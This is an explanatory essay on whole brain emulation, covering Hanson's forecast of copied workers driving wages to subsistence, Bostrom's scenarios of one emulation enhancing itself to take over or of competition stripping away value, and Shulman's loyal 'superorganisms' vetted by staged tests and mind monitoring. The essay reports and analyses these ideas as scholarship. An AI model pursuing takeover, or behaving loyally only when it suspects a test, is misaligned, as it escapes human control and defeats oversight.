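# Whole brain emulation: the case that copied minds could outcompete humans, and whether they threaten human survival

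## What a brain emulation is and how the argument runs

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation was probably still a few decades away. Economists and philosophers took up the idea long before then, because anyone with a spare computer could copy a person who runs as software. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that such copies would multiply quickly and lower wages even as total wealth rose. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) presented that forecast alongside a darker one, that minds multiplying and evolving this fast could cause human extinction unless someone controls them carefully.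 Shulman credited the darker forecast to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

The standard technical account is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The basic procedure it describes is to scan a brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. It borrows the word "emulation" from computer science and distinguishes it from "simulation". A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces those results by mimicking the internal chain of causes behind them, at some suitable level of detail.

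They also state the distinction formally, treating the brain as a system whose state x changes at each step by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input from the senses. The brain's behaviour is an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states. A large language model that writes like a person could at best count as a simulation. Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the field, draws the same contrast in the Allen Institute article, saying that language models reproduce some human behaviour with an architecture quite unlike the brain's.

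The formal version is too demanding if taken strictly. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state grow until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors only have to stay below the level of noise already present in the brain. The copy then does something the original might well have done. For example, an emulated chess player should play in the same style as the original, but need not play the exact game the original would have played.

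Hanson argues that a brain could be copied without first working out how it thinks, and he compares the task to porting software. Suppose a firm needs to move an old accounting program to a new machine, but the programmers have long since left. An engineer who knows what each instruction in the old language does can translate the program line by line without learning how it calculates depreciation. In a brain, the synapses, cells or small clusters of cells take the place of the instructions. Someone who knows how each unit responds to its neighbours, and which units connect to which, can rebuild the whole without understanding its larger organisation.

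Sandberg and Bostrom make nearly the same claim. They think an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which it changes from one moment to the next. They add that researchers would still need some theory of what the parts do, or they wouldn't know which facts to collect or how to tell whether the model worked. The porting comparison matters to Hanson's economics as well as his engineering, because it describes how human-level software could exist while nobody knows how to write it.

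The work needs three technologies, which Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, lists as scanning, cell modelling and computing.

- The scan records the cells of one particular brain, their relevant features and their connections.
- The cell models are rules for how each kind of cell changes its internal state and sends out signals in response to the signals it receives.
- The computer has to hold all of those models at once and run them at a useful speed.

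An emulation also needs some sort of body, real or virtual. Hanson thinks a mind with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but that crude eyes and fingers would be enough for work such as mathematics or writing novels.

Behaving as the owner would doesn't establish that a copy is conscious or that it is the same person as the original. In the top levels of their roadmap's success criteria, Sandberg and Bostrom treat these and the ability to fill a human job or social role as three separate achievements, and they don't assume that any one brings the others. The economic argument depends only on the ability to do the job, and Shulman says that emulations could replace human workers whether or not anyone credits them with mental states. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly measures intelligence purely by behaviour, arguing that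 systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Consciousness still matters when judging the result, because a prosperous civilisation of minds that feel nothing might be worth very little.

### What follows from being software, and what doesn't

Most of the argument depends on copying. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds in general can be copied exactly, quickly and easily if there is hardware to run the copies. A human worker takes nine months to gestate and a couple of decades to raise and train, while a copied contract lawyer, to use Hanson's example, already knows contract law.

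A mind that can be copied can also be saved and restored. If an emulation's body and computer are destroyed, it can be restored from a stored file, losing only the time since the last save. Shulman describes a commercial use for this. An employer could save a worker when she is rested and concentrating, start a fresh copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour or so, though it would create an enormous number of very short lives. Deleting the copies makes the scheme affordable because it frees the hardware for the next copy.

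An emulation's speed can also be adjusted, but faster emulations cost more to run. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and infer that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. On the website for *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed up to a million times it. If so, a subjective hour of thought costs about the same at any speed in that range. A thousand emulations at human speed and one emulation at a thousand times human speed would do the same hours of work at similar cost, but the fast one would finish earlier and keep the work in a single train of thought.

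More hardware doesn't always mean more speed, either. Kaj Sotala (2012) cites Amdahl's law in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n). With f at 95 per cent, a thousand processors give a speed-up of just under 20. The brain is massively parallel, so f may be very high for an emulation, but the serial part still limits the speed-up.

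Several things that people tend to attribute to emulations do not follow from their being software:

- Greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful one, and he doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Emulations might speed up the search for smarter minds, but some further method has to do the improving.
- Easy self-improvement. A mind can have its own code and still not understand it. Sotala expects redesign to be harder for an emulation than for an AI whose builders meant it to be readable, and Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks will work. Trial and error on disposable copies remains open, which is why Shulman takes modification more seriously.
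- Agreement among copies. Two copies are identical only at the instant of copying, and then their experiences pull them apart. Hanson imagines some families of copies as intensely loyal and others as constantly at war.
- Willingness to be deleted. This depends on the values of the person whose brain went into the scanner. Shulman's theory of superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, is about what happens if enough of them are willing.

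### Three outcomes under one name

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Taken literally, the first half would not cover the death of every biological human if emulations lived on, since emulations are also intelligent life that originated on Earth. The paper's abstract more plainly counts "our extinction" in its own right, which is the more useful sense here. The second half of the definition requires no deaths, which makes it easy to confuse three different outcomes.

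One possibility is that humans die, either by violence or from destitution. Hanson himself warns that in a future where robots do nearly all the work, people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

Humans could also survive but lose control. In an extreme case Bostrom describes, one emulation enhances its own intelligence, uses the gain to find further enhancements, and pulls so far ahead that it can stop anyone else from following. The future then reflects the preferences of one person. He classes this as a "shriek", his term for an outcome in which an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. His list of ways intelligent life could suddenly go extinct does not mention emulations.

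In the remaining outcome, minds survive and keep working, but nothing humans value remains. This can happen without anyone seizing power. Competition favours the most productive minds, and over many rounds they lose whatever doesn't help them produce. Shulman reports Bostrom's 2004 version of the worry, in which happiness, conscious experience and humour largely vanish from the future. Bostrom calls this type of slow loss a "whimper".

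Any of the three can occur without the others. Emulations might kill every biological human and still fall in love and tell jokes, as the people they were copied from did. Or humans might live comfortably on the margins of a world they no longer run, which is roughly what Hanson predicts. Some remedies for one outcome could also make another more likely. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could halt ruinous competition but could also permanently take control away from humans.

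### The chain

Put in order, the argument from emulation to catastrophe has seven links.

1. Emulation is possible. Chalmers gives a compact case for this: the brain is a machine, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine, and the emulation will have at least human-level intelligence.
2. It comes early enough to matter. Human labour must still be worth buying when the first emulations start work, so purpose-built AI cannot already have taken the jobs. Hanson stated this condition in 1994. In his 2016 essay he still expected the technology for emulation within about a century, and ordinary software to need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical branch of AI. That forecast predates today's large models.
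3. Copies are cheap and fast, and can do almost any task for less than a human would charge.
4. Growth accelerates. Once factories can turn out workers as quickly as they turn out machines, Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. At present it takes about fifteen years.
5. Wages fall below human subsistence. Copying goes on until pay barely covers an emulation's own subsistence wage, which is the cost of its hardware, power and upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this may be too little for a human to survive on.
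6. Humans lose power. They can no longer earn a living by work, and they depend on property whose security rests with others.
7. Humans die, or the future loses its value.

Most of this is in a single paragraph of Shulman's introduction. In it, emulations that can be copied freely and run at higher speeds come to outnumber humans and undercut them at nearly every task. Economies then double every few weeks or less, wages for most jobs fall below human subsistence, and humans may go extinct. The date, around mid-century, is in the preceding paragraph and comes from the roadmap's estimates. Neither paragraph covers the loss of power, which the rest of his paper partly addresses. Shulman is summarising other people, who don't all believe every step. He cites Hanson for the growth and the wages, and other writers for the extinction.

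Hanson accepts the argument up to the fall in wages and agrees that humans would end up at the margins. But he expects most humans to retire comfortably on their investments in the emulations' economy, not to go extinct, because even a shrinking share of such fast-growing wealth would make them rich. Societies today rarely kill their retirees and take their savings, and he sees a "reasonable hope" that emulations would show the same restraint. The main danger he names is instability among the emulations, such as a war or revolution that would draw in humans too.

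Bostrom and Shulman extend the argument to loss of control and loss of value. Yudkowsky has a smaller role, where Shulman cites him for the general warning about extinction and for the point that competition could force everyone to adopt changes to emulated minds that raise output but risk insanity or altered values.

The steps in the argument also don't all depend on the ones before them. Bostrom's takeover story, in which an emulation enhances itself, requires that emulation be possible, that it arrive before human-level AI, and that enhancement work. It doesn't require the economy to double every month or any change in what humans can earn, so even a decisive objection to Hanson's wage forecast would not rule it out.

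## Hanson's case for rapid growth led by copied workers

Hanson's forecast depends on two assumptions he made in 1994. The first was that computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone could write a human-level mind from scratch. The second was that researchers would learn in the meantime to model the brain's small parts. He based the first on his nine years in AI research, and acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed.

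The condition matters because without human-level software, the economy still needs people, even if machines beat them at many particular tasks. Output would fall a lot without human labour, so most wealth remains in people's ability to earn, and even very rich people keep working. Hanson contrasts this with a world of loyal human-level AIs, where hardly anyone would have a reason to work. He compares having such AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself.

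Labour is also the one input that today's economy can't manufacture. Hanson (2012) told a conference audience in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. Copied workers would remove that limit, which is the main reason he expects such fast growth.

### The contract lawyer

The 1994 essay uses the example of a single emulated contract lawyer to explain the labour market. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and that she keeps her spouse, her paintings and her current job, while the copy starts without them.

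He thinks she might plausibly agree if she expects the copy to have a life worth living. Since the copy can earn a lawyer's wage, this is mostly a question of money. Let w be the yearly wage, E the wealth the copy starts with, r the interest rate, and m the lowest income at which the lawyer would consider life worth living. She agrees when

w + rE ≥ m

E can be negative. If wages are far enough above m, the copy can start life in debt for her brain and body and still be glad to exist while she pays it back. An investor can pay for the hardware and collect repayments from the copy's wages, so copying doesn't require anyone to be rich or generous.

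Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. Most emulated lawyers wouldn't want a copy to live on less than $60,000 after loan payments, but one would be content with $20,000 and a few others with slightly more. They all make copies until the wage falls to about $60,000. Most then stop, but the few continue until the wage barely covers $20,000 plus the loan payments. The profession has grown, but a large fraction of its members are copies of the woman who was content with $20,000, and many lawyers who used to earn a living at it, human or emulated, have had to leave.

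The typical emulation's wishes therefore have little effect on wages, which would fall even if most emulations refused on principle, unless somebody forcibly stopped the willing ones. Hanson does need enough willing lawyers that they can't conspire to keep their pay up, a condition he specifies in a footnote. A family of copies with no rivals could limit its numbers and charge a high price. He expects some families to centralise their copying decisions for this reason, much as software firms charge more than the cost of a copy to recover the cost of writing the program.

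He also describes several things that would slow the process down:

- Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors should keep their jobs longer than programmers.
- People learn most jobs from their co-workers, and it takes time for a labour market to absorb newcomers.
- A large family of copies thinks alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. In contract law it may be an advantage, because the whole family can share one reputation.
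- Some trades would have no trained emulation to copy. In that case copies would borrow money to learn the trade, as long as the expected wage covered the loan.

As far as I can tell from the logic of the example, these only change how long wages take to fall, not whether they fall.

### Which minds multiply

Hanson grants that few people today who would make productive emulations would agree to work for bare subsistence. If values stayed fixed, copying would stop while pay was still comfortable, but he expects selection to remove that limit. As pay drops, only the emulations who still find life worth living keep making copies, so their share of the population grows even if no individual changes her mind. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay.

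The same Darwinian argument applies to ordinary humans, yet they have been getting richer. Hanson attributes this to slow human generations. Over enough of them, values should evolve to favour the largest population that technology can support, but for a few centuries the world has changed too fast for evolution to keep up. With copying, a generation can be as short as the time it takes to build a computer. A copy also inherits its parent's values almost perfectly, which leaves culture less room to change them.

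Selection favours lineages that get the best long-term return on everything they spend, including spending on new copies, training and leisure. Nobody punishes an emulation who declines to copy herself, but her lineage becomes a smaller share of the population and of total wealth as others grow. One who makes too many copies because she likes company also does badly in the long run, since many of them won't earn back what they cost. Hanson therefore expects emulations to keep whatever rest and comfort raises their productivity enough to cover its cost, which would leave them better off than the poorest they could be. They would give up the "frills" that don't meet that test. They would also mostly give up having children, because copying and retraining an adult is much cheaper.

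Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose a lineage spends one unit of money on each of 100 copies and sends them into risky ventures. If ninety fail and lose their hardware, but the other ten return 20 units each, the lineage doubles its money. A mind that regards each failure as a death would turn this down. Hanson expects selection to favor minds that regard failure as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

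According to a footnote, evolved values would be roughly logarithmic in the returns from each short period. This makes sense if a lineage keeps reinvesting, because its wealth is then a product of many returns, which grows fastest when their average logarithm is highest. Such a lineage would gamble freely with single copies but refuse any bet that could ruin the whole lineage.

How far wages fall at first depends on the variety of people who get scanned. Hanson suspects that ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough to meet the demand without cruder methods such as drugs or torture, but this is a guess about people that doesn't follow from the economics.

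### The society in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book starts from the same premise and describes a whole civilisation. Hanson says he assumes cheap emulations and then applies standard findings from many fields, usually assuming competitive markets and light regulation. He also assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive.

Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that employers would copy the best workers, so most emulations would descend from the few hundred most productive humans. He said he was already too old to have a chance of being one of them. The book's website says that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Their members would be about as elite as today's billionaires and Olympic gold medallists. The first scans would destroy the brain and would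 be of people at the peak of their careers, while later scans would be of younger people who can still learn.

In Hanson's scenario, short-lived copies much like the ones Shulman describes do most of the work. Hanson calls them "spurs" and estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, though whatever the copy learned is lost. In a 2012 talk, he gave the example of a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off and remembers an easy life of two hours' work a day, although the copies together work 2,000 hours a day.

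The faster emulations run, the closer together they have to live. A person's fastest reaction takes about a tenth of a second, so a virtual meeting feels natural if a signal can make the round trip in that time. A mind running s times faster than a human has only 0.1/s seconds. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so it can make the round trip in that time over a distance of at most about 15,000/s kilometres. A human can meet anyone on Earth this way. An emulation at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, has to stay within 15 kilometres of her colleagues, and at 16 million times the limit is about a metre. Hanson therefore predicts a few huge, dense, hot cities, with cooling pipes taking up roughly half their volume.

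Fast minds also make good managers. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three layers contain 21 bosses. Hanson would replace them with one emulated person running 21 times faster, which would eliminate the meetings those bosses hold with each other.

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that humans retired on their investments would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", just as shareholders are in charge of a car company without assembling any cars. Hanson agreed that biological humans could own most of the emulation economy "for a while". According to the book's website, extrapolation from earlier eras suggests that the whole age of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar, though an emulation running at the typical speed would experience one or two thousand years in that time. A year or two is short for a human retirement,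 and Hanson says it's hard to see past the end of the era.

These forecasts depend on different assumptions. In the 2012 talk, Hanson separated what follows from any big, rich future, what follows from any machine that can be copied and can replace most workers, and what requires emulations in particular. The table applies a similar distinction to the main claims.

| Forecast | Does cheap copying alone imply it? | What else it needs |
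|---|---|---|
| A population explosion and very low wages | Nearly | Rival suppliers of copies, and no effective limit on copying |
| Humans living on investments | No | Humans who own assets, and property rights that hold |
| Workers who argue, gossip and fall in love | No | Minds that come from human brains and resist redesign |
| About 1,000 clans earning most wages | No | Large differences in ability, and employers free to pick the best |
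| Short-lived copies doing most of the work | No | People who accept ending, and tasks that need little lasting memory |
| Dense cities of very fast minds | No | Running costs proportional to speed, and gains from working close together |
| Workers who tend to be married and religious | No | Today's links between such traits and productivity carrying over |

Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), complained that the book's reasoning isn't very rigorous even if one grants the technology. This criticism weakens the lower half of the table more than the top row, because a forecast about religion or city layout depends on several further assumptions all being true. A reader can reject those forecasts without refuting the contract lawyer example.

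### Allow it, tax it, don't delay it

Hanson's advice in 1994 rests on the claim that total wealth rises even as wages fall. If so, it's possible to make almost everyone better off, and a ban would forgo that gain. He also doubts that a ban would hold. Without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop emulations anyway, and people might make copies in secret even under a world government. So if voters force politicians to act, Hanson would prefer that they tax emulations and give the money to whoever loses out. He notes that, counted per head, this tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich, because each copy earns so little.

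Hanson advises individuals to stop depending on wages. Someone who owns shares in the firms that lend to emulations receives part of the emulations' pay as loan repayments, and could stop working and still grow richer. People could also sell part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. This strategy depends on the law letting lenders enforce their loans, for instance by refusing credit to anyone whose copy has deliberately defaulted.

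In an undated post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a way to insure against robots taking most jobs. The event could be defined as the proportion of people in the labour force falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. A share in a global index fund is then split into two claims, one that pays the share if the event happens by some date and one that pays it if it doesn't. The prices of the two claims must add up to the price of the share. If a share costs $100 and traders think the event has about a one in ten chance, a worker might pay $10 for the first claim, ignoring any effect of the event on share prices. If the event happens by the set date, she gets the whole share. An investor who thinks it won't happen can buy the other claim for $90.

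Hanson argues against delay because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up the scanning and modelling, so the first emulations would start out faster and cheaper to copy. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly every job before anyone else could enter. The change would then be more sudden and more unequal, and Hanson thinks sudden changes carry more risk of war and social breakdown.

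The book's website has a more precise version, based on which of the three enabling technologies arrives last. If computing power arrives last, Hanson expects that people will see the transition coming and many can take part. If scanning is last, he expects that they will still see it coming but few can take part. If cell models are last, he expects that few can take part and the transition will be a surprise, which would explain why he recommends speeding up research on cell models.

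The argument works only if the delay doesn't slow hardware progress, because less cheap computing would build up if chips were delayed too. A delay could also give people time to buy the diversified assets and insurance that Hanson wants them to have, and he doesn't weigh that benefit against the drawbacks.

### The exchange with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes called the essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He and Hanson argued by email in the spring of 2006, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Much of the debate is about what Hanson meant. Hughes read him as a libertarian cheering on a future in which a few successful emulations rule over the rest. Hanson replied that he wasn't a libertarian, had predicted no ruling elite, and was forecasting, not recommending.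 Economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it's the easiest to analyse. The essay's text mostly supports Hanson, although it contains more advice than "forecasting" suggests.

Hughes wanted a basic income, strong action to slow a rapid transition, and limits on how many copies emulations could make. He imagined a law reserving 30 per cent of every emulation's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson answered with an example of how an employer could evade regulation. In it, hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not report him.

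To stop John, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or know how many workers any given product would require. They would have to do this everywhere, since one country without the rule would attract all the business. Hanson concluded that enforcement would take global governance, and Hughes wrote, "Here we agree." Hughes was more hopeful that cheap surveillance would make enforcement affordable. Even so, Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising emulations' wages more than tenfold, which would bring them to only $10 a year in his example.

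Hanson and Hughes never agreed on whom redistribution should help. Hughes said "Rich to Poor will do nicely". Hanson pointed out that a clan of a billion copies living at subsistence is very poor per head but very rich as a family, while a human with a much larger income may still be closer to starving because humans cost more to keep alive. And the poorest might be the emulations that a wage law prevents from existing. Hughes thought that only existing people have rights, so limiting copies wrongs nobody. Hanson counts creating a life worth living as a good thing, and has never been troubled by the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be better than a small population of excellent ones. I suspect this is their main disagreement. Someone who shares Hughes's view of possible people can accept every step of the lawyer example and treat it as a reason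 to restrict copying.

### From emulations to digital minds

Hanson still discusses the emulation scenario. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, lists a 2026 talk by him under the title *The Age of Em*. But his blog posts from mid-September to late October 2026 are largely about "cultural drift", his theory that modern societies change their norms with too little selection to keep them adaptive. None of the titles mentions emulations, and one from 25 September is called "Don't Other AIs".

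Where emulations do appear, it is usually in the same sentence as AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes an earlier post in which Hanson expected AI to bring the next jump in growth, "Perhaps in the form of brain emulations" but perhaps in more alien forms. In another undated post, Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he reasons that falling fertility will shrink the population and halt innovation after a bit more than 50 years' worth of progress at past rates. He says human-level AI or emulations could solve the population problem if either came in time. He then repeats the 1994 argument, applied to digital minds in general, that people can make them faster than the economy can grow, so if regulation allows it, their wages soon fall to subsistence.

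He now sees that selection pressure as a benefit. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people who wouldn't let capitalism reshape human life much further will let it shape the culture of AIs. He also opposes strict human control of digital minds and strong limits on their reproduction. He writes on Overcoming Bias that such control "looks a lot like slavery to me".

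Hanson's economic argument also applies to digital minds that aren't emulations, but it is less reassuring when applied to them. A purpose-built AI that can do a lawyer's job can be copied as cheaply as an emulated lawyer, and Hanson said in 1994 that his advice to diversify was the same if AI came first. But the workers he described fall in love and remember being human because they are copied from human brains. He told Horgan that emulations inherit their desires from evolution, whereas programmers can write a program's desires directly. If AI takes the jobs first, the argument for falling wages may still hold, but it no longer gives a reason to expect the minds doing the work to be anything like people.

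## Bostrom and Shulman on competition and control by copies

Hanson expects selection among emulations to keep only the rest and comfort that are profitable, and to drop everything else. Bostrom worries about how much might be lost in this way. He has also described the opposite problem, in which one emulated mind gets so far ahead that nobody can compete with it. Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that emulations make a takeover more likely and endless competition less likely, because of what groups of loyal copies could do.

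### One mind takes over

In Bostrom's 2002 takeover scenario, one emulation keeps enhancing itself until nobody can catch up. It could start by running faster, adding computing resources or streamlining its architecture. If later enhancements come suddenly, everyone else is still near the human level when the emulation starts inventing technologies that only it has. Bostrom says that in the worst case, a world reflecting such a mind's preferences would be "worse than worthless".

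The scenario depends heavily on suddenness. Anyone who can afford the hardware can run a mind faster or give it more resources, so a lasting lead probably has to come from better architecture, which rivals would need time to discover or steal. Bostrom offers no evidence about how far anyone could streamline a copied brain, and Hanson assumes that only limited tweaks would work. Bostrom also gives this scenario no probability of its own, only a subjective estimate of at least 25 per cent for existential disaster from all causes combined.

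### What competition might remove

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) begins by assuming that nobody takes over. It argues against the belief that evolution tends to produce better and better forms of life. Bostrom points out that past progress is weak evidence for this belief, because only planets where things went well have observers to look back. He then describes two ways that evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while eliminating everything people care about.

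In the first, neuroscientists learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An emulation who does her own accounts finds that she can rent an arithmetic module more cheaply. Later she rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and manages her life. Emulations who keep these abilities, like people who knit their own cardigans, may enjoy using them but are less efficient, and over time the ones who outsource replace them. The result could be a rich, technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom fears this loss of consciousness, but he doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans. He cites companies and states as precedents for complexity without experience, since most people assume they feel nothing beyond what their members feel.

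Bostrom admits that modules might work well only when they fit one another closely, and that the most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind. A footnote refers to Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on why firms exist, and to the large economic literature on when a business should make something itself or buy it. Firms would be pointless if buying were always cheaper, so their existence is some evidence that bundling can survive competition. But nobody knows whether the same holds for the parts of a mind, or which bundles would be conscious.

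In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive, high-intensity work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone reproduce or earn. He argues that this isn't absurd because, much as Hanson says, human tastes haven't caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, but hardly any men do. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, come closer to having as many children as possible, with an average of nine per woman.

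Copying would let selection catch up quickly, and expanding into space wouldn't relieve the pressure on resources for long. Even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, they would gain new resources at a rate roughly proportional to t², where t is time. A freely copying population can grow exponentially, as eᵗ, which eventually overtakes t².

### Peacocks, poems and auditors

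Play and art might survive because they impress others. Biologists explain the peacock's tail in the same way. Only a fit bird can carry such a burden, so the tail is a reliable sign of fitness. Bostrom uses the phrase "flamboyant display" for features and behaviour like this, which use up resources and have little direct use but are hard to fake. Poetry, parties, sport and the Moon landings may be human examples. An emulation who had to prove her intelligence to employers and allies might still benefit from being witty.

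Bostrom has three doubts about this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations reproduce by copying, so they might not need such displays. Second, they might have easier ways to prove their quality. Banks already rely on a borrower's financial statements rather than his Rolex, and an auditor might be able to inspect an emulation's mind directly. Third, a display can use up a lot of resources and still be worthless in itself. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. Future signals might resemble the nightingale's song or, in Bostrom's words, "the toad's monosyllabic croak".

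The biology is good evidence that selection can preserve behaviour that uses a lot of resources and is apparently useless for a very long time. It's much weaker evidence about which behaviour would survive among minds that can show each other their contents. Bostrom says he isn't predicting either scenario and wants only to undermine confidence that things will go well by default.

Bostrom's main disagreement with Hanson is probably about how far anyone can take a mind apart. Hanson assumes that brains are hard to redesign, so the emulated workers he describes still gossip and fall in love. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario requires mental modules that can be cleanly separated. If Hanson is right, that scenario can't happen until people understand brains much better. The scenario of endless drudgery depends less on redesign, because employers could copy the people who like work most.

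They also disagree about how to judge the result. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's notes on part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists reasons why it's unclear whether hard-working emulations would be happy. For instance, employers might select people who enjoy their jobs, and happiness might or might not make people work harder. The notes also quote Hanson's advice that anyone tempted to reject such descendants should first find out how they live and what they take pride in, as parents should before disowning a child. He grants that someone who does this might still reject them.

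### Why a local remedy fails

Bostrom calls minds that still care about more than output "eudaemonic agents". He says they could lose to more efficient minds either by running out of resources and dying, or by keeping everything they own while their share of the world's wealth falls towards zero. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the more efficient minds would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Hanson is much less troubled by a shrinking share as long as total wealth grows fast enough.

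One possible remedy is to stop ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing. Bostrom thinks random copying errors would be easy to prevent, since an emulation can check that a copy is identical before running it. But learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules could produce minds with unexpected characters. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure, and there is no decent way to remove them from the population.

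He therefore prefers to change the economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds, so that businesses outsourced only the tasks where it helped most. Leaving this to private spending might not work. The more productive minds could steal from the others or lobby for favourable laws, and values could drift over the generations. People might also free-ride. A million people might all want a future that contains art and friendship, but each would spend her money on something else, knowing that her own contribution would make almost no difference.

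A single country can't solve the problem. If it taxes its most productive minds, it grows more slowly than a country that doesn't, and selection resumes between countries. Its leaders might even foresee this and drop the tax in advance. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long, because it has no outside competitors that could overtake it if it became less productive.

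*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes such a world order as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxes. The definition is broad enough to include a world democracy, a dictatorship, a moral code that its followers enforced well enough to direct the whole society, or an emulation who enhanced herself and took over. Bostrom's remedy for endless competition is therefore the same kind of world order that the takeover he warned about in 2002 would create, but with better values.

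Bostrom acknowledges the danger of a bad singleton. If an ordinary state stagnates or turns brutal, other states can overtake or invade it, and some of its people can leave. Under a singleton, there would be no other state to intervene and nowhere to go. He still thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, mainly because human organisation has grown over time from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies. This argument extrapolates from a past trend, and he names technologies that could work against that trend, such as cryptography.

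### How Shulman's superorganisms form

Shulman argues that how likely emulations are to solve this coordination problem depends on how many of them will accept deletion for the sake of a group. He begins with the saved worker whose copies each do one short task and are then deleted. To show how much this might raise output, he cites studies of how sleep loss, rest breaks and long hospital shifts affect human performance. This is among the best-supported parts of the paper, although the studies can't establish his guess that output would rise severalfold. For a longer job, the worker studies the material and then saves a new snapshot, whose copies each do part of the work.

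Shulman thinks training could matter more in the long run. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them all, and start the next round from the best performers. It would delete the others to free their hardware. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most such experiments would leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only on the person experimented on, which would give the group an advantage that others couldn't simply copy.

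The same methods could produce reliable loyalty. Examiners could give copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and monitor the software that runs their minds. Once they found a saved state they trusted, they could make any number of copies with the same motives. To keep those motives from drifting, each copy would agree to end after a limited time and be replaced by a fresh one. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that emulations can't always tell a staged test from reality, so they would suspect a test whenever something unusual happened and be especially loyal then.

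But the trick only preserves motives that the examiners have correctly identified. If they miss a flaw in the original, every copy has it.

Shulman gives several reasons to think enough people would agree to deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and someone who accepts this may not mind being deleted if a very similar copy continues. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned towards saying that she dies. Other people might see deletion as death and accept it anyway, like a soldier willing to die for her country.

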